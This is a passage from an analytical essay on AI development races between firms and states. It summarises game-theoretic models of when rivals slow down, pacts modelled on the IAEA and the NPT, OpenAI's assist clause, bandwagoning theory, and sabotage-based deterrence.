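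The obvious reply to critics of race rhetoric is that the competition is real whatever anyone calls it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) expected many AI arms races because many countries would find military uses for the technology. The critics concede part of this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call rivalry between the two superpowers inevitable for now, as does Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having but think it is no different from a lead in any other competitive industry.

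Both sides therefore agree that competition exists but disagree about what losing would mean. If AI has no finish line and rivals copy each advance within months, as Arbel and Tokson argue, then second place is tolerable and enmity should be low. If the first country to build a superhuman system could dominate the rest, enmity should be high, and people who say so are describing a real danger. Arbel and Tokson admit that a system able to improve itself might produce a lasting lead, but they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up.

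The reply is convincing for companies, which compete for customers, researchers and money and would keep doing so if politicians stopped mentioning China. It is less convincing for the two governments, whose actions don't always match their words. The Trump administration calls AI a race that America must win, but it has repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this as a sign that the United States has not been racing consistently either.

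## Whether anyone slows down when a disaster would hit everyone

At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer to slow down if every competitor did the same (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Several economists have since modeled when companies would slow down without anyone forcing them. In these models, a disaster hurts every company, including a company that is behind and did nothing to cause it, so a company that gives up is still at risk from what the others do.

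### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms start with equal technology and advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm that stops keeps its technology but can never resume. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Until both firms stop, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, depends only on the more advanced firm.

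Suppose one firm has already stopped. If the other continues a little longer, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing everything. It should continue as long as the percentage gain is greater than the probability of that loss.

The gain depends on how far the rival got. A firm with a close rival still has many customers to win from it, while a firm that is far ahead already has most of them. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which firms compete for market share and the hazard grows as the technology advances. With one set of their values, the formulas give these results:

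| Technology level at which one firm gives up | Level at which the other stops | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.91 | 44% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.79 | 64% |
| 3.47 | 3.47 | 78% |

The top row shows what Fudenberg and Koh call the monopolist's stopping point, because the rival never started. They prove that the leading firm goes at least this far in every equilibrium.

The bottom row is the upper limit, where continuing isn't worth the danger to a firm even if its rival stands still. Each firm knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. Up to that point, they may race as if each kept wrongly expecting the other to stop at any moment.

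With these values, both firms go to the upper limit in the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate. If market share depended more steeply on technology, one firm would stop first and the other would go somewhat further, but neither would reach the limit.

A firm might still give up early because it ran out of money or wrongly thought it had lost. According to the table, giving up makes the race safer, especially if it happens early, but it can't reduce the chance of disaster below 44%. This lower limit is Fudenberg and Koh's result, but applying it to a firm that loses hope goes beyond their paper, in which the firms start level and know their exact positions in the race.

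Fudenberg and Koh also suggest that a concession could be less helpful if the second firm's technology adds to the danger when it is close to the leader's. The second firm's exit would then make continuing safer for the leader, and they conjecture that the leader might race for longer.

The other change lets the danger continue after everyone has stopped. A firm then compares its gain in profit with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. Suppose the discount rate is 10% and going further would add 0.05 to the hazard. The firm needs a gain of 25% to continue if the hazard is already 0.1, but only 10% if it is 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It can apply to a firm that isn't behind, because the constant danger makes the firm's future worth less.

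### When a rival may never stop

The results so far assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If the news takes time, a firm that stops first falls behind and the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In their numerical example, though, the news would have to take more than 15 periods on average, in a race where disaster typically strikes after one. Slow news alone is therefore a weak obstacle to stopping in that example.

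Distrust is a bigger one. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. In the same example, the possible outcomes are worth the following multiples of a firm's current profits per period:

- Both firms stop now: 10
- Both race forever: 1.18
- One stops and the other never does: 0.74 to the one that stops

If news takes two periods on average, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three zones of trust:

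| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Nobody ever stops |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Willing firms may all stop at once or may race forever |
| Above 17.4% | Willing firms are increasingly sure to stop as trust rises |

In the middle zone, a firm would stop if it expected its rival to stop at the same moment, but it won't stop first. Above that zone, stopping first is worth the risk unless the rival is likely to stop anyway. At a trust level of 50%, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4%.

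These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. But trust does not protect anyone from a rival that really won't stop. If each firm has a 50% chance of being unwilling to stop, there is a 75% chance that at least one is, and one is enough to make disaster certain.

Faster news can also do harm. At a trust level of about 8%, willing firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each firm would rather wait to see whether the other has stopped, so neither does. Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods.

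Fudenberg and Koh don't explain why a firm would never stop. A laggard that dreads defeat and keeps gambling could look to the leader like such a firm. Against a rival that never stops, racing is worth 1.18 to the leader and stopping only 0.74. A leader that misreads the laggard may therefore race to disaster against a rival that would have stopped. This is an inference from the payoffs, not a claim by Fudenberg and Koh.

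### When firms can slow down and speed up again

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, up to a top speed of 1. Safety research also advances, at a constant speed g below 1, and the level it has reached is called the safety threshold. Technology below the threshold is harmless. Above it, the hazard depends on how far the leader has gone past the threshold, and it continues during a pause.

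In the pattern they describe, the laggard races until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety research if necessary, then advance at its pace.

The leader pauses only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise, it would give up years of growth by pausing and still be in danger for most of that time, so it races forever.

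Whether firms pace themselves depends on how the hazard compares with the growth they would give up. A firm's profits grow at a rate of α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate of β as its rival's capability rises. Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − g to a firm's capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth.

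The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant level that would make racing equally valuable. They find three cases:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

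In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, which makes the cutoffs 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard 0.9. For two firms that are level at the safety threshold, pacing together is worth 0.4 to each and racing is worth 0.345, so both would prefer to pace.

However, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. By slowing down, it gains only a short period of safety and loses its lead. The firms can therefore keep racing even though both would like to stop.

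In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about a race to deploy AGI first. Competitors deploy it even when they expect doing so to harm them more than it helps, and greater danger widens the gap between what they do and what would be best for society. One likely reason the results differ is that a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can get its rival to slow down by slowing down first, whereas waiting in a race to deploy may just let the rival win.

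A laggard that races adds no danger in this model until it catches up, because the hazard depends only on the leader. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the laggard should keep racing, since slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait for it. The capable laggard described earlier, by contrast, could cause a disaster while still behind.

Suppose the laggard leaves for good, the hazard above the threshold is always 0.9, and the other values stay the same. For a leader at the safety threshold, pacing is now worth 0.5 and racing 0.526, so the leader races and disaster eventually follows. If the laggard had stayed, the two firms could have paced themselves forever without any risk.

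While the laggard was competing, restraint was worthwhile for the leader because racing would have led the laggard to race too, cutting the leader's profits. Once the laggard quits, the leader can race without that loss. Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss a laggard that quits, but they prove that racing is the best response in this range whenever a rival's future path is fixed, as it is for a rival that has quit for good. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on its own still paces.

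A concession makes the race safer in *Racing to Ruin*, where a close rival mainly gives the leader a reason to go further. It can make the race more dangerous in this model, where the prospect of racing against a close rival can hold the leader back.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a firm could stop pacing and build a lead before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh find that the delay before release matters only between the two cutoffs, where pacing can survive a short delay but not a long one. With the values above, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.61 units of time if the hazard is always 0.9, but only 0.09 if it is always 0.6. They suggest that companies could commit to revealing their progress earlier, for instance by letting outside evaluators work inside them.

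### Why a company stays in a race it wishes did not exist

A company may keep racing even if it thinks the race as a whole will do more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed and the danger rises.

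Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for each firm, but they still race. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a disaster would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm "may as well participate".

In an invented example, three equal firms are racing. A safe victory is worth 10 to the winner, and a disaster, which has a 30% probability, is worth −30 to each firm. Staying in the race is worth about −6.7 to each firm. A firm that quits gives up its chance of winning but still faces the disaster, so quitting is worth −9 if the probability of disaster stays at 30%. Quitting is better only if it lowers that probability to below about 22%.

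The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to a firm that has almost no chance of winning. It gives up little by quitting, so even a small reduction in danger or a small saving in money would be enough reason to quit.

More resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on danger depends on the number of firms. Dziuda says that when there are few competitors, extra resources may make them safer because they can do more safety work as well as move faster. So the effect of a laggard's exit could depend on whether its staff and computers go to the remaining firms or leave the industry. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not draw this inference in their public account.

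They also argue that if one company can convincingly commit to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. Gan tries to quantify how much this would achieve.

### One laboratory's restraint and a rule for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal laboratories during the period often called takeoff, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A disaster caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake.

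| | Research share of computing power | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No advantage in being faster | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for racing are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the research share at 50%. Gan then makes the contest just important enough for laboratories to choose that share. The other two rows are the model's results, which depend on further assumptions, for example that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize for winning is half of what the laboratories have at stake.

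The common rule is the one best for the laboratories themselves. It leaves out the benefits customers would lose by waiting and any harm a disaster would do to the rest of the world. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the chance of disaster would fall only to 47%.

Laboratories race in this model because being early helps them win the prize, and because each bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If Gan first makes each laboratory take full account of the danger it adds, removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of that improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the chance of disaster under racing is 25% instead of 75%. The contest is important at both levels of risk, but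 it isn't always the main cause.

If only one laboratory adopts the research share that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. Most of that drop comes from the one laboratory's own restraint. By Gan's formula for the total hazard, the chance of disaster would still fall to about 61% if its rivals didn't respond.

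When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals become more likely to win and might even speed up. Gan shows that in a three-way race, the rivals slow down slightly if the prize is worth more than three times the business that each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. This qualifies the more hopeful claim by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. The model also implies that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

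A laboratory that quits removes its own third of the hazard, which would reduce the chance of disaster from 75% to about 60% if the others carried on as before, though they would slow down a little. Gan's comparison of races with three and two laboratories shows a larger fall, to 53%, but it assumes that the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories.

### What a laboratory does if it thinks the race is decided

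The laboratories in Gan's model are evenly matched, but the formula for their best choice also works for a laboratory that thinks its chance of winning is better or worse than its rivals'. The last column below gives the smallest cut in cumulative hazard for which it would accept one more month of delay. A higher number means a stronger motive to hurry.

| Chance of winning, as the laboratory sees it | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay |
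|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 5.4% |
| 33% | 8.3% |
| 67% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.9% |

Gan did not publish this calculation for unequal laboratories. For scale, a laboratory spends 50% of its computing power on research when the level is 8.3%, 11% when it is 5.0% and 0.33% when it is 0.75%. The 0.75% level applies when the laboratory's chance is exactly zero or one.

A laboratory that is sure it has lost has nearly the same reason to slow down as one that is sure it has won, because speed barely changes either one's chances of winning. Gan also assumes that every laboratory keeps its existing business if there is no disaster, so the loser still has something to protect.

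However, a laboratory would have to be very far behind to lose hope. By Gan's formula, one that finishes 18 months after two evenly matched rivals still has an 11% chance of winning the prize, because customers may switch to a later model. That chance still gives it a strong motive to hurry.

Gan's model is probably too optimistic that a leader will slow down once it believes it is safe from its rivals. The laboratories in the model have little reason to hurry apart from the contest, because their payoffs exclude revenue earned along the way. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, better technology brings in more profit even without a rival, so a leader that has won may keep developing it. A real leader with a secure lead would still want better products to sell, and would slow down only if it thought the danger outweighed those profits.

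A leader may also underestimate how long it can pause without losing its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers a race between countries in which the laggard advances partly by learning from the leader. The laggard has less left to learn as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. But computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a rival that secretly resumes development can catch up, and the less time the leader has to respond.

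## Joining the leader, bargaining with it or attacking it

In most of the models above, a competitor that thinks it cannot win either keeps racing or stops. States and companies can also side with the leader, demand something in return for stopping, or try to stop the leader by force. All of these affect how careful the leader can be, because they change the gap or the enmity between it and its closest rival.

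### Why states usually resist a stronger power

In international relations, states are said to balance when they join forces against a stronger power and to bandwagon when they side with it. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) brought the word "bandwagoning" into the field, expected states to balance. He thought that states want security above all and that the stronger side threatens it, so states that are free to choose join the weaker side.

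Walt (1987), in *The Origins of Alliances*, agreed that balancing is far more common, but argued that states balance against threats, not power alone. A powerful state is more threatening if it is nearby, well equipped to attack and apparently hostile. He used this to explain how the United States could lead an alliance much stronger than the Soviet Union's without driving its members away.

Walt also allowed for exceptions. In the summary given in Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), bandwagoning becomes somewhat more likely when a state is weak, when it lacks credible allies, or when a war is nearly over and its outcome is settled. A race for a decisive technology could meet all these conditions. If only two countries can build it, a third has few allies to turn to, and a race that looks decided resembles a war that is nearly over.

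Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, argues that resistance to a rising power first grows and then collapses. Up to a point, more power makes a state safer because it attracts allies and deters enemies. Beyond that point, its allies start to leave and neutral states turn against it. Germany, for example, was stronger but less secure in 1908 than under Bismarck in 1887. If a state still becomes too strong for any coalition to defeat, resistance is useless and the others side with it.

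On this account, the leader in a technology race should face the most resistance when its rivals think it is dangerous but can still be stopped. Fiammenghi accepts that balancing fails if a power rises too quickly for others to organise, which could easily happen with a technology that gives a sudden advantage.

### Joining for profit

Schweller thinks Walt found so little bandwagoning because he studied how states respond to serious threats and defined bandwagoning as giving in to them. That definition leaves out states that join a stronger power because they hope to gain something. Mussolini, for example, declared war on France in 1940 to get a share of the spoils, although France posed no threat to Italy.

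In Schweller's account, the side a state takes depends on how much it would sacrifice to get what it wants compared with how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has. States that are satisfied with the existing order defend it, even if this means joining the stronger side. Dissatisfied states join a rising power that promises change. Others join because they think a movement represents the future, and Schweller claims that the Soviet satellite Sputnik won over more countries than military pressure ever could. He offers no evidence for that comparison, and his historical cases show that bandwagoning for profit happens, but not how often.

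The three theories predict different behaviour from a state that expects a rival to win a decisive technology:

| Theory | What the laggard does |
|---|---|
| Waltz | Pools its resources with other laggards |
| Walt | Resists if the leader seems threatening, unless it is weak, has no allies or thinks the race is decided |
| Schweller | Joins the leader if it expects to gain more from a new order than it would lose |

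Companies can probably profit from joining the leader more easily than states can. A state that submits to a rival may lose its independence, but a company's owners can sell it to the leader at a good price, and its researchers can change employers.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead over the next competitor divided by enmity. If enmity is 0.8 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, its safety is 0.5. If two laggards pool their work and halve that lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.25. If the runner-up instead joins the leader and the next competitor is 0.8 behind, the leader's safety rises to 1, the maximum. Teaming up against the leader may protect the laggards from domination, but in this model it makes a disaster more likely.

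Bandwagoning lasts only if the leader keeps its promises. After Napoleon defeated Russia in 1807, he offered Tsar Alexander more territory, and Alexander became his ally against Britain. Prussia, which Napoleon had also beaten, lost a third of its land and had to accept French garrisons. By 1813 both countries were at war with him. Schweller thinks the coalition that defeated France would never have formed if Napoleon had not kept attacking his own allies. A laggard deciding whether to join an AI leader also has to consider whether the leader will keep its promises, since the laggard may lose its bargaining power once the leader has won.

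### A pact that keeps the laggard's threat alive

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a deal that the leader would still want to keep after the laggard has stopped racing. They take the idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In their model, two states can do research in each period at a cost of 1. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both sides. Any discovery new to both sides could be transformative AI, which ends the race. Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state gets the full benefit of what it alone knows, and the two split the benefit of what both know.

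Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The leader is certain to win, the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is testing new technology.

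In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery in each period, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative. An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period. Winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing it costs 4. Whether the pact works then depends on the gap:

| Gap in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
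| 1 | Prefers to race | Willing to share | Race |
| 2 | Willing to stop | Willing to share | Pact |
| 3 or more | Willing to stop | Prefers not to share | Race |

When the gap is too small, the laggard's chance of winning is too good to give up. Handing the laggard a discovery halves what the leader earns from it, a loss of about 8.6 over time under the model's payoffs. The leader will accept that loss to avoid a race it might lose, but not when the gap is so large that it is nearly certain to win.

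The race continues at large gaps because even a laggard with no hope of winning benefits from doing research. In this example, one period of research brings it about 3.4 in future benefits from ordinary discoveries, against a loss of 1.25 that includes the expected damage from its own accidents. A distant laggard would quit without a pact if ordinary discoveries were worth much less, and no pact would be possible at any gap if they were worth much more.

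High stakes can help the leader and the laggard reach a deal. If the penalty for losing the race is only 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard is willing to stop at any gap, but the leader is never willing to share because it no longer fears a race.

In this model both states know how far apart they are, but the result suggests how a mistaken belief could ruin a deal. A laggard that is two discoveries behind but thinks it is one behind will refuse a pact that would have suited it. A laggard that knows it is three behind has a reason to pretend it is closer, since the leader will make concessions only to a serious rival. So a competitor that privately thinks it has lost may talk as if it could still win, to get better terms.

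### Why money may not work

Paying the laggard to stay out is unlikely to work because either side could break the deal. If the leader pays in one sum, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If it pays in instalments, the gap grows while the laggard is idle, until the laggard can no longer catch up and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to return to the race just before that point. The leader foresees that in turn and would stop paying earlier still, so the agreement never starts.

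Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard never falls further behind and can always threaten to resume racing. Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only sharing knowledge works, mostly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off, and others in which only money works.

The pact can hold despite some secrecy. A laggard that can do research in secret may still prefer not to when the breakthrough is distant or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at fixed intervals, though a leader whose research goes badly may run out of discoveries to share and appear to have cheated. Stafford and Trager test these problems separately, but real rivals would face both at once.

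A pact generally depends, though, on each side being able to notice when the other breaks it. This reason to welcome openness is missing from Armstrong and colleagues' model, where competitors choose only once and cannot punish each other.

### The nuclear bargain

Stafford and Trager's test case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but the ban offered other countries little in return. Those countries objected to a permanent division between states with the bomb and states without it. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build nuclear weapons within a decade, so the superpowers needed their signatures. In the final treaty, they were promised access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers committed to disarm eventually but set no date.

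In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase within ten years in the number of countries with nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build them today, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the treaty for this. They see its history as an example of their middle gap, because the countries demanding concessions were close enough to worry the superpowers but not so close that they preferred to keep pursuing weapons.

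The model fits only partly. India and Israel, which were among the closest to a bomb, never signed, as it would predict. But Sweden was also close and did sign. Many other signatories had an ally's nuclear protection, so they could give up the bomb without giving up the security it offered.

Historians also disagree about whether there was a bargain. Stafford and Trager cite Dane Swango, who argues that in 1968 the United States was not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Suppliers began to require treaty membership only after India's nuclear test in 1974. Some studies have found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

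Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, concedes that the nuclear non-proliferation system failed to stop several countries from getting the bomb. But in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*, he calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

A pact over AI would be harder to design. Reactors and bombs have much in common, but inspectors can look for enriched uranium. With AI, an older model from the leader may give a laggard most of what it needs to build the forbidden one. The treaty also came more than twenty years after the first bomb ended the race to be first, so it is better evidence that latecomers will accept a lasting second place than that a rival will drop out while it could still win.

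### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger for the promise.

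The clause makes sense for a laboratory with low enmity, which mainly wants AGI to go well and can give a careful rival more time for safety by conceding. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and a company that wants to keep racing will be tempted to conclude that the rival isn't.

The promise survived OpenAI's change of corporate structure in October 2025, at least on paper. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the company's original plans, lists the promise as preserved along with the rest of the charter. Under an earlier plan, the promise would have lapsed by default.

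OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained another commitment that depended on AGI. It had long said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) traced OpenAI's wording of this clause over the years and found that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026. When a promise depends on a milestone that nobody can define precisely, the parties can easily renegotiate it before it takes effect.

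OpenAI's conduct doesn't suggest that it expects to use the assist clause soon. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that it had overtaken Anthropic, according to *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (Stan, 2026). This implies that it had been behind a company that presents itself as safety-conscious and had responded by building a better model. OpenAI could fairly reply that being behind is not enough to trigger the clause.

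The company now also stresses the dangers of concentrated power, which a merger of the two strongest projects would increase. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman praise competition for helping to prevent this. They propose shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Rules that applied to every developer would let OpenAI slow down without giving up first place.

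Competition law is another obstacle to joining a rival. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. A company that openly stopped competing in order to help the market leader could expect a similar lawsuit.

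### Attacking before it is too late

A state that expects to lose may prefer to fight while it still can, even though war destroys things that the two sides could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that the two sides may fail to agree on a division because a state that is gaining power can't commit to not using that power later.

In an invented example of the problem, two states divide benefits worth 1 in total over many years, including 0.1 this year. The laggard in a technology race has a 50% chance of winning a war today and taking everything. Next year, the leader's new technology will cut that chance to 10%. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

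An attack now is worth 0.4 each to the laggard and the leader. An equal division would give each of them 0.5, so both would prefer it. But a year from now an attack would be worth nothing to the laggard, and the leader would have no reason to keep giving it half. The most the leader can do is hand over all of this year's benefits, which are worth only 0.1, so the laggard attacks.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, emphasises the size and speed of the shift in power. If the laggard's chance of winning fell by 6 percentage points a year in this example, the leader could concede enough each year to prevent an attack. If a technology is expected to change the balance of power within months, the leader has no time to make such gradual concessions.

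Powell also rejects the idea that states fight because some prizes can't be divided. They could draw lots for such a prize, with odds that reflect their strength, and avoid the destruction of a war. But the loser might not accept the result. So even if rivals could not share control of a superhuman AI, a deal would still be possible, but it would fail because they couldn't trust each other to keep it.

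The attacker acts on a belief that its rival is about to succeed, and that belief may be false. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In The Economist's account, Grossi does not endorse their claims that Iran was about to build a bomb, but he also criticises Iran's rulers for boasting that they had everything they needed to make one and then asking the world to believe that they never would. If the leader in an AI race exaggerates its progress to impress investors or discourage rivals, it could frighten a rival in the same way.

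### When the leader's own job is at stake

The people who decide whether to fight may have less to lose than their country. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, study citizens who can't tell whether their leader is managing a war well and who remove leaders after a defeat. The threat of removal discourages leaders from starting foolish wars. But it encourages them to continue a war that is going badly, because any defeat would remove them and a worse one would do them little further harm.

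Suppose a country would lose 10 by accepting defeat now. If it fights on, it has a 10% chance of winning and gaining 20, and a 90% chance of being defeated and losing 30. The country should stop, because it would lose 25 on average by fighting on. But its leader is certain to lose office if the country stops, and has a 10% chance of staying in office if it fights on.

The chief executive of a company that is losing an AI race may be in a similar position. If the board will dismiss the chief executive for coming second, he or she has no more to lose from a reckless launch than from conceding, even if the launch is much worse for everyone else. A laggard's enmity can therefore look higher than its interests justify. A board or political party would reduce this danger by promising to keep a leader who concedes in time.

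### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the threat of attack to create stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, fearing either domination by the winner or a disaster if the winner lost control of its AI. Because each state knows this, none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe the major powers are already in this situation.

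The sabotage could begin with spying and with hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. To keep the conflict under control, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections.

If such threats worked, they would reduce the pressure to race, because a leader gains little by cutting safety if its rivals will stop it from winning. But the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in several ways. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can retaliate afterwards, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A state must therefore recognise a bid for dominance while the work still looks much like ordinary commercial research. Waiting for proof may leave it too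 late to act, so it may have to act on suspicion and risk attacking a project that was no threat.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. Destroying a data centre delays a project but doesn't erase what its researchers know, and the owner can spread its computers over many sites or put them underground, so a state might need to attack repeatedly. It might not dare to bomb a nuclear-armed rival, and a leader that expects this will ignore the threat.

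The effect on safety could be the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues intend. A leader that fears sabotage near the end of the race has reason to hide its progress and hurry through the period when it is vulnerable. Outside testing takes time and reveals how far a project has got, so it might be among the first safeguards the leader drops.

Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that even an imperfect threat can make a bid for dominance less attractive, and that a delay of even a few months may give rivals time to negotiate. That seems right, but only if someone uses the delay to reach an agreement. Without one, easy sabotage makes a preventive attack more tempting, because the laggard has less to lose by attacking.

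### What decides between them

A second invented example brings these choices together, using the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues. A laggard with an enmity of 0.8 expects the leader to win and to succeed safely with a probability of 90%. It can do one of three things:

- Wait, which is worth 0.18.
- Attack, at a cost of 0.1. The attack has a 50% chance of reopening the race, which would be worth 0.4 to the laggard. Otherwise the leader still wins.
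- Join the leader in return for a share of the benefits that would lower its enmity to 0.4. This is worth 0.54 if the leader keeps its promise and nothing if it doesn't.

The last column gives the chance of the leader keeping its word above which the laggard prefers to join:

| Change to the example | Value of waiting | Value of attacking | Trust needed to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.19 | 35% |
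| Enmity is 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 67% |
| A larger share lowers enmity to 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 26% |
| An attack has an 80% chance of working | 0.18 | 0.26 | 47% |
| An attack has a 20% chance of working | 0.18 | 0.12 | 33% |

High enmity makes the laggard want to attack, but it also makes the laggard easier to persuade to join the leader, because it expects little from waiting. A laggard that doesn't much mind the leader winning has no reason to attack and needs more trust before it gives up its independence. The leader can make joining more attractive by offering a better second place, but it will be more tempted to break a larger promise.

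Early in a race, an attack on the leader might work, but the laggard may still hope to win without one. Late in the race, the leader may be too strong to attack, so the laggard can only wait or join. The most dangerous period is in between, when the laggard has lost hope of winning but can still stop the leader. A leader that wants a deal should therefore offer it before the laggard loses hope. The laggard should also be able to enforce the deal afterwards, as the knowledge-sharing pact is meant to allow.

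## Past technology races in which one side thought it had lost or won

Governments rarely admit during a race that they are losing, but their archives may later show what they believed, what evidence they had and how wrong they were. Five races from the Second World War and the Cold War are well enough documented to compare. For each, the questions are what a government believed about its position, whether it then hurried or took less care, whether it cooperated with its rival, and what else might explain its behaviour.

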